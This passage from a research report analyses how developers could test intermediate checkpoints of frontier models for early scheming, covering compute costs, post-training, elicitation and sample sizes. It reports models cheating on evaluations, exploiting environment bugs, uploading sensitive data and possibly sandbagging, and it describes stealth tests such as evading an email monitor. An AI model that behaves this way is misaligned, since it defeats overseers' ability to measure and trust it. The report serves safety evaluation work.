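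The table also shows that the tests would have to begin early in a run. In the 64-fold example, the previous model has 1.6% of the new model's effective compute. The new run passes that level after 4% to 5% of its tokens, and every later checkpoint has more effective compute than the previous model.

*Cerebras-GPT* (2023) estimated that the penalty for departing from the best ratio is similar for models of very different sizes, so the pattern may hold at the frontier too. But the 20:1 ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, and developers often train small models for much longer because they are cheaper to run. The OLMo 2 model that Bhagia and colleagues studied was trained on more than 570 tokens per parameter, and for such a model the result reverses. By the fitted formula, its halfway checkpoint matches a smaller model with the same ratio and 59% of the compute, so the last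 doubling of tokens is equivalent to only a 1.7-fold increase in compute.

### Loss as a guide to ability

All of this assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested that assumption by training models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 tasks in English and Chinese, such as reading comprehension and mathematical word problems. At a given loss, models of all three sizes scored about the same. The researchers then trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with a schedule matched to the length of its training run. These models also followed a common curve on each task, and their intermediate checkpoints showed the same trend with more scatter.

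To judge whether a checkpoint and a smaller model are equivalent, a tester should compare their losses instead of their compute. This works only for models in the same family. Du and colleagues used the same data, architecture and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) for all their models, and they note that losses measured on different data aren't directly comparable.

On four of the harder tasks, every model scored at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The pattern remained when Du and colleagues used measures that give partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain it. Such a threshold makes raw checkpoints riskier to rely on, because a checkpoint with a loss just above it would show no sign of an ability that the same model might have after a cooldown.

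Studies differ on whether models with equal loss still have equal ability after fine-tuning. Du and colleagues limit their claim to models prompted without fine-tuning, and cite earlier work in which differences in architecture caused models with the same loss to perform differently once fine-tuned. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found no such difference between models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters from a single family, OpenLLaMA. Both findings can hold if the difference depends on architecture. In that case, a developer could use checkpoints in place of smaller models of the same design, at least for ordinary tasks.

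### Noise between checkpoints

A model's score also fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next. Bhagia and colleagues measured this over the last ten checkpoints of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. On MMLU, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.3% of the average, but on OpenBookQA, a science test with only 500 questions, it was 2.5%. A tester can't tell from one checkpoint whether a small rise or fall on a short test is real.

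One solution is to average scores over several checkpoints. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (Glocker, Kukk and colleagues, 2025) smoothed its results over 20 checkpoints, citing Heineman and others' finding that smoothing makes it easier to tell which of two models is better while both are still training. But this means running every test many times, which is hard to do when each test takes weeks of specialist work. It would also blur a sudden jump in ability, which is what a tester looking for early scheming most needs to see. Averaging the checkpoints' weights reduces both problems. It leaves only one model to test, and it should blur jumps less because the best averaging windows in Hägele and colleagues' experiments covered at most 2,500 steps.

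Outsiders can study such questions only when developers publish their checkpoints. Du and colleagues wanted to include Meta's LLaMA models, but had to read the values off graphs because the intermediate checkpoints weren't available. The largest model seemed to perform worse than its loss implied during the first tenth of training, and they could not tell whether this was real or came from how Meta had smoothed the graphs. Snell and colleagues worked directly with OpenLLaMA's published checkpoints, and Du and colleagues also used Pythia, another open model family. The most useful checkpoints for the cooldown method are those from before the learning rate falls. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, released these for three small models of historical Polish that cost about $104 to train. Publishing them therefore need not be expensive, though researchers can learn little about scheming from models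 of 47 to 349 million parameters.

### What a ladder of small models can forecast

With a model ladder, a developer trains several very small models and extrapolates from them, rather than building a model at every step. Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then forecast how two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would perform on eight multiple-choice tests. The ladder used 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for the two larger models combined.

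Each forecast had two stages. The first used a formula with the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' to predict a larger model's task loss, a measure of how much probability it gives the correct answers. The second converted task loss to accuracy using a fitted S-shaped curve, since weak models guess at random and strong ones approach a perfect score. Both stages are necessary, because predicting accuracy directly from model size and data gave an average error of more than 30 percentage points.

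With both stages, the forecasts had an average error of about 4 points, and on four of the eight tests they were within 2 points for both targets. This is impressive because the largest run on the ladder used only about 1/80 of the compute of the 7-billion-parameter model and about 1/200 of the compute of the other target. Both forecasts therefore extrapolated further than the full 64-fold example. Forecasts from the same ladder for a 32-billion-parameter model had larger errors.

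The errors varied by test. On the harder version of ARC, a set of school science questions, the forecasts were off by about 17% of the true score. Errors tended to be larger on tests where scores fluctuated more between checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.82 across ten tests. A developer can therefore measure this fluctuation in its largest ladder model to predict which forecasts are likely to be less reliable.

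More fundamentally, ladders need small models to show at least some of the ability. The usual test format requires a model to read all the options and pick a letter, which models can't do until they have several billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues instead compared the probability a model gave to each answer separately, a measure on which even small models improve steadily. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and concludes that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. The ladder succeeded partly because it measured something that is not emergent in this sense.

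Bhagia and colleagues also measured their target models before the final stage of training, when the OLMo 2 developers lower the learning rate further. Their forecasts therefore exclude any gains from that stage.

### Bringing an ability forward by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast abilities that small models don't yet show. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear in even weaker ones. They fine-tuned checkpoints on different amounts of data, recorded the loss at which each amount first raised performance above chance, and fitted a curve. They then extended the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt to estimate the loss at which a model should have the ability without fine-tuning.

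They tested this on four benchmarks where larger open models already had the ability, so they could check their predictions. Using only models too weak to do the task unaided, they located the point where the ability appears to within 0.1 nats of loss on all four, and in many cases more closely. In some cases the forecast worked for models with up to four times more compute. They also found that checkpoints from one run worked as well as separately trained models, which saves the cost of training smaller models separately.

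By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, an error of 0.1 nats corresponds to a four- to sixfold change in compute for a model with 3 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The data differ, so the conversion is rough, but an error at the top of that range would be as large as the look-ahead itself. Even a fourfold look-ahead covers only two steps at r = 2 and one at r = 4. A developer could therefore use the method to anticipate problems with its next model, but not with the model at the end of a 64-fold scale-up.

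### Choosing a method when the worry is scheming

These methods serve different purposes, and a careful developer would probably use several. Before a large run, a developer can use a ladder to forecast ordinary abilities for about 1% of the run's cost, but has to train an intermediate model separately to examine one directly. Once the run is under way, cooled-down branches are the better choice because the developer can use them to test what the model in training can do, at 5% to 20% of the compute of each stop. Fine-tuning can give some advance notice that an ability is about to appear.

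Developers can also grow one model out of another. Glocker and colleagues expanded a model with 180 million parameters into one with 572 million by copying and rescaling its weights so that its output stayed the same, then continued training. Earlier work had found that growing a model can be much more efficient than training one from scratch. If this worked at the frontier, each model a developer tested would be the starting point for the next, and little of the compute would be wasted. But their experiments adapted small models to new languages, which is very different from frontier training.

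Branches may be more useful than separately trained smaller models for testing scheming, even at the same loss. A network can reason internally only through its layers, and small models usually have fewer. In Bhagia and colleagues' ladder, the small models had 12 to 16 layers, while the targets had 32 and 40. A smaller model might therefore be less able to reason without writing anything down than a checkpoint with the same loss, in which case a developer that tested only the smaller model would underestimate how well the final model could hide its plans. This is a conjecture, but branches would be less affected because they have all the layers of the final model.

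None of the studies described here tested a scheming-relevant capability. Snell and colleagues mention deception as a reason to want forecasts, but their experiments use exam questions, arithmetic problems, common-sense questions, judgements of grammar and programming tasks. These tasks have known correct answers, so researchers can measure small improvements in the probability that a model gives them. It is less clear what would count as a correct answer in a test of whether a model can act unnoticed, or what data a developer would use to fine-tune a model for that ability. There is also no strong reason to expect a model's goals to follow from its loss.

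A developer could test the methods on a model it has already finished. If it kept the files, it can start a cooldown from a checkpoint long after the original run has ended. For example, if the finished model can tell when it is being tested, the developer could run cooldowns from several earlier checkpoints to see whether that ability grew gradually or appeared all at once. It could then compare the resulting models with smaller models that have the same loss.

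## Post-training and eliciting the abilities of each intermediate model

A cooled-down branch is still only a text predictor. It does not reliably follow instructions, use tools or work on a task over many steps, so it could fail to scheme in a test simply because it lacks these abilities. The developer therefore has to post-train it before testing. One doubt about frequent testing is that repeating this work at every stop would be slower and more expensive than the pre-training. That depends on how much post-training a test needs and how much of it the developer can carry over from the previous model.

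### The stages between a checkpoint and a meaningful test

The most detailed public figures are for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, with sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the models were trained, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours for each stage (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Each size has an instruction-following version, which answers directly, and a reasoning version, which writes out a long train of thought first.

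Before post-training, the 32-billion-parameter model went through two short phases, one on higher-quality data and one on long documents. Together they took 5% as many GPU-hours as the main pre-training, about the same as a short cooldown. A developer could use the same data in the cooldown of each branch to supply some of the skills that a raw checkpoint lacks. Tests of agents need the training on long documents, because the record of a long task can fill tens of thousands of tokens.

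The developer next instruction-tunes the model by training it on example answers, some with the reasoning written out. The developer can reuse these examples for the next model but has to find the best learning rate again. Ettinger and colleagues tried four rates at once, on 256 chips each, for 36 hours. They then spent about 12 hours evaluating the resulting models and merging the best, so the stage took about two days.

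Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. It takes very little compute. Each run in a full set of trials took about 18 hours on 64 chips, though an unstable cluster stretched the stage over several days.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning and tool use takes far more compute. The model attempts each problem many times, and a checking program or another model scores the attempts. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens for the Olmo 3 reasoning models. Generation took about eight times as long as the training step that followed, and Morrison and colleagues report that the chips assigned to training were idle about 75% of the time. A developer can reuse the problems and checking programs for a new model, but that model has to produce its own attempts. Some problems also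 stop being useful, because a model learns nothing from a problem it always gets right. The Olmo team discarded those that its model already solved too often.

| Stage for the 32-billion-parameter model | Reasoning version (GPU-hours) | Instruction version (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reasoning examples (shared) | 18,070 | 18,070 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | none | 647 |
| Preference training | 661 | 775 |
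| Reinforcement learning | 95,900 | 5,706 |
| Total | 114,631 | 25,198 |
| Share of pre-training | 10.4% | 2.3% |

The last stage takes little compute but a lot of skilled work. Testers write prompts and build the software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and retry after an error. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, they should work closely with the post-training team and keep a "low-refusal" version of the model, trained with fewer safety restrictions, so that refusals don't hide its abilities. They also have to work out whether a failure comes from a bad prompt, a broken tool or a real limit of the model. They can reuse most of the software for the next model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* adds that when a model is only an incremental improvement, testers may be able to estimate the gain from elicitation using earlier assessments, whereas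 a larger jump calls for more experiments. Smaller steps therefore make each intermediate model somewhat less work to study.

### How the share has grown

For a long time, post-training used a negligible share of training compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent 2.664 million GPU-hours on pre-training the model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and only 5,000 on post-training, or 0.2% as much. That figure understates the compute involved, because the model learned its reasoning from outputs of DeepSeek's R1 models, whose own training isn't in the total. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pre-training cost. For that model, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in mathematics, programming and four other fields with large amounts of reinforcement learning, then used them to generate training data for the final model. It also built over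 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts for agent tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes again training a separate expert for each field, then combining them by training a single model to learn from all of them.

The post-training share is therefore about a tenth for both the Olmo reasoning model and DeepSeek-V3.2, but neither is at the frontier, and the share can be much higher. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, reports that 85% of the compute in its Composer 2.5 model went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That is nearly six times the compute in the base model. The figure is Cursor's own and may include further pre-training on code. At that ratio, a developer could not repeat the full post-training for every intermediate model and would have to divide the reinforcement learning itself into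 steps.

These are shares of GPU-hours or cost, and the shares of FLOP are smaller. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model used about 41% of its chips' peak speed in pre-training, while Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in the main text of their analysis and less in the appendix.

These figures cover only the runs that produced a released model, and finding the right recipe took much more compute. Across both sizes and all versions of Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues count 138,000 GPU-hours in the final post-training runs and about twelve times as many, 1.64 million, in the experiments before them. Together these exceed the 1.28 million GPU-hours of the final pre-training runs. The team also used 4.9 million hours on an older type of chip, mostly to generate and filter data for post-training. The estimated emissions from those hours were slightly higher than those of all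 the final runs combined.

If a developer repeated this research at every stop, post-training would dominate everything else, but the developer has little reason to repeat it. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models of up to 7 billion parameters and then quickly applied it to the larger one, whose main pre-training used 4.5 times as many GPU-hours. The recipe therefore worked, with some retuning, across a step slightly larger than r = 4. Even with all the experiments included, post-training took only 21% of the 8.3 million GPU-hours the team spent on Olmo 3, because pre-training and its data needed many experiments too.

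Labour is harder to count than compute. The Olmo 3 report lists about 30 core contributors for the entire project, from data collection to release, which gives an upper limit on the post-training staff for a small model but little guidance for a frontier one.

### One stop, with cheap and with full post-training

Post-training makes b, the fraction of a full run's compute that each stop needs, vary with scale, whereas the earlier estimate assumed it was constant. The compute for reinforcement learning depends on the size of the model and the number of tokens it generates, and hardly at all on how long the model was pre-trained. The larger Olmo model is 4.6 times the size of the smaller one and trained on 2.1 times as many tokens in reinforcement learning, so it should have needed 9.8 times as many GPU-hours, which matches the actual ratio.

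A branch from the final training run has as many parameters as the final model, so the same post-training recipe takes as much compute on either, however early the branch is taken. A separately trained smaller model takes less. If a developer keeps tokens and parameters in proportion, halving the training compute cuts the parameters to 71% of the original number, and the compute needed for a fixed recipe falls with them.

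The calculation below uses the halfway model from the 64-fold example at r = 2 and assumes that the final model resembles the larger Olmo. "Light" treatment is 2.3%, as for the instruction version, and "full" treatment is 10.4%, as for the reasoning version. All amounts below except b are percentages of the final model's pre-training.

| | Branch of the final run | Separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training or cooldown | 5% | 50% |
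| Light post-training | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Full post-training | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Total with light treatment | 7.3% (b = 0.15) | 52% (b = 1.03) |
| Total with full treatment | 15.4% (b = 0.31) | 57% (b = 1.15) |

At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, the branch would cost about $160,000 with light treatment and $340,000 with full treatment. For comparison, Anthropic used to have a rule of spending 1% of compute on elicitation.

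Over all five intermediate models, the cooldowns add 14% to the final run, light post-training adds 11% and full post-training adds 52%. If the models are trained separately, pre-training adds 97% and full post-training adds 21%. Post-training is therefore the main overhead only if the developer branches the intermediate models and fully post-trains each one. If the branches get light post-training instead, it adds about as much as the cooldowns.

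At the earliest stops, a branch takes more compute than a separate small model. A branch taken 3% of the way through the run takes compute equal to 11% of the run after full treatment, of which the cooldown is only 0.6%. A separate small model with the same training compute takes 5%, including its post-training. Using separate models for the two lowest stops and branches for the other three would reduce the total from 66% to 57%.

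Post-training adds proportionally more calendar time than GPU-hours. The 32-billion-parameter model needed about 47 days for pre-training and 9 for post-training, a ratio of 19%, while the ratio in GPU-hours was about half that. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips. The two accounts of Olmo 3 give slightly different reinforcement learning hours, so the 10.4% figure should be read as roughly a tenth.

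### Why a weakly tuned model looks safer than it is

Under-elicitation means that a test measures less than the model can do. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompts, tools, agent software and fine-tuning. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have raised the benchmark score by the same amount. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase and some to more than a twentyfold one, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Testers who miss a single technique could therefore underestimate a model by more than a whole step at r = 4.

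More recent models suggest the gap is still large, although nobody measured it in the same units. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scored 43.8, and its predecessor OLMo 2, at the same size, scored 31.0. After post-training, the Olmo 3.1 reasoning model scored 96.2 and the OLMo 2 instruction model scored 49.2, so the lead grew from 13 points to 47. The comparison isn't clean, because the newer base model had already seen written-out reasoning in its late training phases, which prepared it for post-training. Still, a tester who had applied OLMo 2's post-training to the Olmo 3 base model would probably have missed much of what it could do.

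Post-trained versions of the same base model also differ in ability. Morrison and colleagues report that, compared with preference training, reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3's scores by 8 to 13 points for instruction following and 5 to 6 points for complex reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes an experimental variant, Speciale, which DeepSeek trained only on reasoning data with a weaker penalty for long answers. DeepSeek reports that the standard version performs about as well as GPT-5 and that Speciale surpasses GPT-5. A developer that had tested only the standard version would have underestimated its base model.

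If the intermediate models get only light post-training and elicitation, the last step is larger than the developer intends. Suppose a lightly treated model behaves like a fully treated one with 1/e of the compute. The developer gives the final model the full treatment because it wants to sell it, so a planned step of r from the final intermediate test to the finished product becomes a step of r × e. With r = 2 and e = 5, a developer that believes it is doubling effective compute is increasing it tenfold. The first two of the five intermediate models would also look weaker than the model the developer started with, so testing them would reveal nothing new.

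Deliberate underperformance makes this worse. Ordinary under-elicitation comes from the testers' side, so more effort tends to reduce it, and testers can estimate it from earlier models. If a model holds back on purpose, the shortfall depends on the model's own abilities and aims, so it may be small for one model and large for the next. An estimate based on an earlier model that did not hold back would then be too low, which is dangerous because testers would underestimate the new model's abilities. Reinforcement learning may not correct the shortfall either, since it can only reinforce what the model tries. The Frontier Model Forum suggests cross-checking a model's answers, examining its reasoning, and testing further when a score is unexpectedly low. Further testing of low scores works best with closely spaced models, because testers need a trend to know what score to expect.

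### Shortcuts and what each may miss

The simplest way to save effort is to use the same post-training recipe for every intermediate model. This also makes the models easier to compare, since any difference must come from the base. Some evidence suggests that this works. For its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained a smaller open model from the Qwen family further on code at three levels of compute, then applied reinforcement learning to each result. More training on code led to better performance after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used the same post-training strategy on two successive base models, and users who compared the resulting models' answers rated them about equally. But DeepSeek had designed the second base to match the first at a lower running cost, so this doesn't show that a recipe still works well when ability doubles. A recipe that suits a weak model may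 give a strong one problems that are too easy and agent software that hinders it.

A developer could also run reinforcement learning only briefly. Ettinger and colleagues did something similar when they skipped the fine-tuning stages and trained the 7-billion-parameter base model directly with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, precise instructions and a general mix. This lets researchers see how pre-training data affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. But nobody knows in advance where the gains will stop. The Olmo reasoning model kept improving when the team extended a run of about five days by three weeks, so a test after the first few days would have understated its abilities.

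Light fine-tuning on examples takes even less compute, and Snell and colleagues' work suggests that it can bring out some abilities before they would otherwise appear. A developer could also distill the previous model by training the new checkpoint on its outputs. DeepSeek found that models trained on its specialists' outputs performed only marginally below the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap. Distillation could therefore give a new checkpoint most of its predecessor's skills with very little compute. But it would mainly show the developer whether the checkpoint can do what the old model did. The abilities that matter at a new stop are the ones the old model lacked, and its outputs contain no examples of them.

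Light treatment has another defect specific to scheming. Reinforcement learning may shape a model's aims as well as its abilities, for instance by teaching it to get a high score by any means the checking program doesn't detect. A checkpoint that skipped this stage might lack the inclination to scheme even if it had the ability, in which case its good behaviour would be weak evidence of how the finished model would behave. This effect is argued rather than measured, but it is a reason to prefer at least some full treatments to many light ones.

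One compromise is to give the full treatment only once every few steps. The table compares four plans for the 64-fold example, all using branches of the final run. It assumes that the range in which scheming is visible has width w = 2 and is equally likely to begin anywhere in the scale-up. It also assumes that testers notice scheming whenever the treated model is in that range. The values of e come from the gains that Davidson and colleagues found for single techniques. They are only illustrative, because the gap between light and full treatment for scheming-relevant capabilities is unknown.

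| Plan | Extra compute | Chance of detection, e = 5 | Chance of detection, e = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment at five stops (r = 2) | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Full treatment at two stops, light at three | 42% | 73% | 61% |
| Full treatment at two stops only (r = 4) | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Light treatment at five stops (r = 2) | 26% | 61% | 28% |

The last two plans cost almost the same. With light treatment at every doubling, the chance of detection is 1 − ln e / ln 64, which equals 50% at e = 8. A developer does better with many light stops if light treatment hides less than an eightfold difference in compute, and with a few thorough stops otherwise. A developer can estimate e for ordinary tasks by giving one checkpoint both treatments and comparing the results with those of its other models. At Olmo's ratios, this test would cost about a tenth of a run, and it seems sensible to do it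 before choosing between the plans.

The developer could adjust the schedule as it goes, giving every branch light post-training and adding full post-training whenever a score departs from the trend. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice, in which developers use easily measured indicators during training to identify the models that need closer assessment. It also warns that developers can't yet reliably test one checkpoint and then confirm that later ones haven't changed much. And if an ability appears only after long reinforcement learning, light post-training would miss it, and the developer would never know to run the full version.

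### When a released model pays for its own post-training

So far the full cost of post-training has been counted as overhead. A developer that releases each intermediate model would object that this is ordinary product work, which customers pay for. This is a reasonable objection because companies already post-train and release models far more often than they pre-train them. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, using harder tasks and giving more attention to qualities such as communication style. DeepSeek and the Olmo team also released improved versions without pre-training a new model from scratch. Developers also lightly post-train unreleased models as part of normal development. For example, Ettinger and colleagues judged candidate data mixes partly by how well the resulting base model could be post-trained.

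A developer that already releases a model after every fourfold increase in compute has only three extra models to post-train at r = 2. These add 39% to the final run instead of 66% if they are taken as branches. If the developer also sold those three models, the only overhead left would be work that customers don't need, such as making the low-refusal version and eliciting abilities that no product uses.

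The models a developer wants to sell are often not the ones it most needs to test. Releasing several models on one base doesn't fill the gap between that base and a much larger one. The halfway branch, which is closest to the final model, makes a poor product because its successor is already in training. On Olmo 3's timetable, it would be on sale for about three weeks before the finished model replaced it. Few customers would switch to a model for so short a time, and the developer would still have to prepare documentation, safeguards and servers.

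Each release also gives rivals a chance to imitate the model by training on its outputs. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. A developer that releases every intermediate model gives rivals a series of increasingly capable models to learn from, and the income from those releases has to cover what the developer loses to imitation as well as the cost of post-training.

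## Testing each intermediate model for scheming-relevant capabilities

A developer has to test each intermediate model for early signs of scheming, whether or not it sells the model. Some tests measure whether the model can scheme when told to, and others record what it does without that instruction. The developer also has to give the model long tasks that resemble real work, and people have to read at least some of the records. The testing takes little compute compared with training, unless the developer wants to rule out rare behaviour.

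### Tests of stealth and situational awareness

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* describes a public suite of capability tests from Google DeepMind. Five test stealth (the ability to get around oversight) and eleven test situational awareness (the ability to work out one's own circumstances and use them). Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue in the paper that a model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm by scheming. A developer could therefore rule out such harm by showing that the model lacks at least one of these.

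Each stealth test gives the model an official task, a secret side task and some form of oversight.

| Stealth test | What the model has to do | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Make a user miss a meeting and leave no evidence | 65 out of 100 | 76 out of 100 |
| Decision sabotage | Steer someone towards the weaker job applicant without arousing suspicion | 45% of trials | 32% of trials |
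| Strategic rule breaking | Resolve as many support tickets as possible under rules that occasional checks enforce | 49% of the maximum | Close to the best models |
| Classifier evasion | Put confidential information in emails that a monitor reads | 16% of trials | 56% of trials |
| Oversight pattern | Do the same when the monitor reads only some emails | 35% of trials | Similar |

The situational-awareness tests run the model as an agent on a simulated user's computer and give it a goal that it can't reach until it notices something about its own set-up. For example, an undisclosed setting may cap the length of its answers. When the researchers explained the settings, the models succeeded far more often, so their earlier failures came mainly from not noticing the problem.

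Each model tried each test 50 times. A model passed a situational-awareness test if it succeeded in at least 20% of attempts, and a stealth test if it beat the average of the better half of the people who tried it. The best models passed two of the five stealth tests and three of the eleven situational-awareness tests, though the main text and the results table are inconsistent about whether Gemini 2.5 Deep Think passed strategic rule breaking. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are more useful for showing how the suite works than for judging current systems. The human standard is also rough, because as few as five people tried some tests.

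Phuong and colleagues consider their safety argument valid for a model "and its immediate successors" as long as the model passes fewer than four of the stealth tests or fewer than nine of the others. The gap between a model's results and those thresholds therefore has to be large enough to allow for capability gains in any model the developer builds before it next runs the suite. This is more plausible for a successor with twice the effective compute than for one with 64 times as much.

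Deep Think never succeeded on the oversight-pattern test, although the less capable Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 35% of the time. The reported interval for Deep Think, 0 to 28%, suggests about ten attempts, and a model with a 35% success rate would fail ten times in a row only about 1% of the time. Deep Think may have refused the task, or the prompt may not have suited it. Testers would also have to consider sandbagging, which the suite has no safeguards against.

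### What a model does without being told

The suite measures only ability, because its instructions tell the model to be stealthy or break rules. Tests of propensity check whether the model does so without being told to. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used what it calls deployment simulation, in which the new model responds to real conversations originally held with an already released model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about 1 in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. OpenAI blamed this on overeagerness, which is different from scheming, but the same method could reveal either.

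Replaying the same conversations with each intermediate model would show whether misbehaviour was becoming more common. But those conversations contain only the kinds of work people gave an earlier model, and a more capable model will get harder tasks with more opportunities to misbehave.

Long tasks that test such opportunities are scarce. The updated suite of software tasks from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, included 31 that would take a person at least eight hours. METR had measured how long people took on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Even one attempt at each of the other 26 would take at least 208 hours of skilled work, and some attempts would fail. The wages would be modest, so the harder part is probably finding enough qualified people with a day or more to spare.

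METR uses the suite to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The upper bound is more than four times the lower, a wide range for a developer trying to tell neighbouring models apart. Comparing two models on the same tasks should be more precise, because part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. But the newest models already succeed at most of the suite.

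Evaluators also have to decide whether cheating counts as success. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

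Reading every record by hand is impractical, so testers use language models to search for suspicious ones. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, screened 1,634 transcripts this way. They found eight cases where an agent had found a benchmark's answers online, and others where an agent booked a flight with the wrong credit card. They then checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand. This shows how many of the flags are correct, but not how many cases the search missed, which matters more for scheming.

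### What the tests cost to run

Kapoor and colleagues also reported the cost of running nine models on nine agent benchmarks, which covered coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The average cost of an evaluation ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to over $450 on the most expensive. They skipped one evaluation that they expected to cost $20,000. The software around the model also had a large effect on cost. Two set-ups on the same benchmark cost $171 and $1,577 but differed in accuracy by only two percentage points.

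If each variant of a test gets 50 attempts, DeepMind's suite takes roughly 1,150 automatic attempts per model, which cost about $2,100 at $1.84 each. A developer that ran ten times as many attempts at all five stops of the 64-fold example with r = 2 would spend about $106,000, or 0.03% of the $390 million that GPT-4.5's final run may have cost. The main exception is decision sabotage, which needs human participants. Phuong and colleagues ran 53 sessions for one Gemini model and 109 for another.

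These prices may not last. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that from April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the price of reaching any given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Both can be true because record-setting models are larger and reason at greater length. For example, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

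At the low end of that range, the cost of testing would grow about as fast as leading developers' compute budgets. At the high end, a $2,100 suite would cost $12 million after three years. But nineteen months of data, with only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, are a poor basis for such a forecast. The average price of running SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, stayed roughly flat. Developers should also pay less than the market price to test their own models, because they pay only the cost of running them.

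### How many runs it takes to rule out rare behaviour

If a model misbehaves independently on each run with probability p, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n runs is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance is about 5% when pn is 3, so a tester who sees no misbehavior in n runs can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n.

For the 50 attempts in DeepMind's suite, this gives 6%. Phuong and colleagues used a slightly more cautious two-sided interval and report an upper limit of 7.1% for models that never succeeded, which means such a model might still succeed once in every 14 attempts.

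Suppose a developer wants to show that its model schemes on fewer than 1 in 10,000 long tasks. At that rate, a model that did a million tasks a day would scheme 100 times a day. The developer needs 30,000 runs with no scheming. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs would have only a 10% chance of including a case, and a test of 10,000 runs would have a 63% chance.

| Cost per run | Cost of 30,000 runs | Share of a $390 million training run |
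|---|---|---|
| $1.84 (average for Kapoor and colleagues) | $55,000 | 0.01% |
| $100 (assumed, for a long task) | $3 million | 0.8% |
| $3,000 (o3 on ARC-AGI) | $90 million | 23% |

At $100 a run, testing all five intermediate models would cost $15 million, or about 4% of the cost of the final run. If each run took four hours, 1,000 machines working in parallel would finish the 30,000 runs for one model in five days. But a person who spent 20 minutes on each transcript would need more than five years of full-time work to read them. If the developer used a language model to screen the transcripts and it missed half of the real cases, then after 30,000 runs without a confirmed case, the developer could only conclude that the rate is below 2 in 10,000.

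More common behaviour is easier to find. If a model shows the behaviour in 1 in 400 tasks, the rate OpenAI reported, then 1,200 tasks give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Showing that the rate has changed between two models takes far more tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 400 to 1 in 200, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer needs about 7,400 tasks at each stop.

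The calculation also assumes that the runs are a fair sample of the model's future work. Running the same 100 tasks 300 times each mainly shows how the model behaves on those tasks. If the model schemes only in a situation that none of them contains, more repeats won't reveal it. Beyond a few hundred runs, a developer would probably learn more by varying the tasks and looking for situations in which the model schemes often enough to be caught quickly.

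### When the model recognises the test

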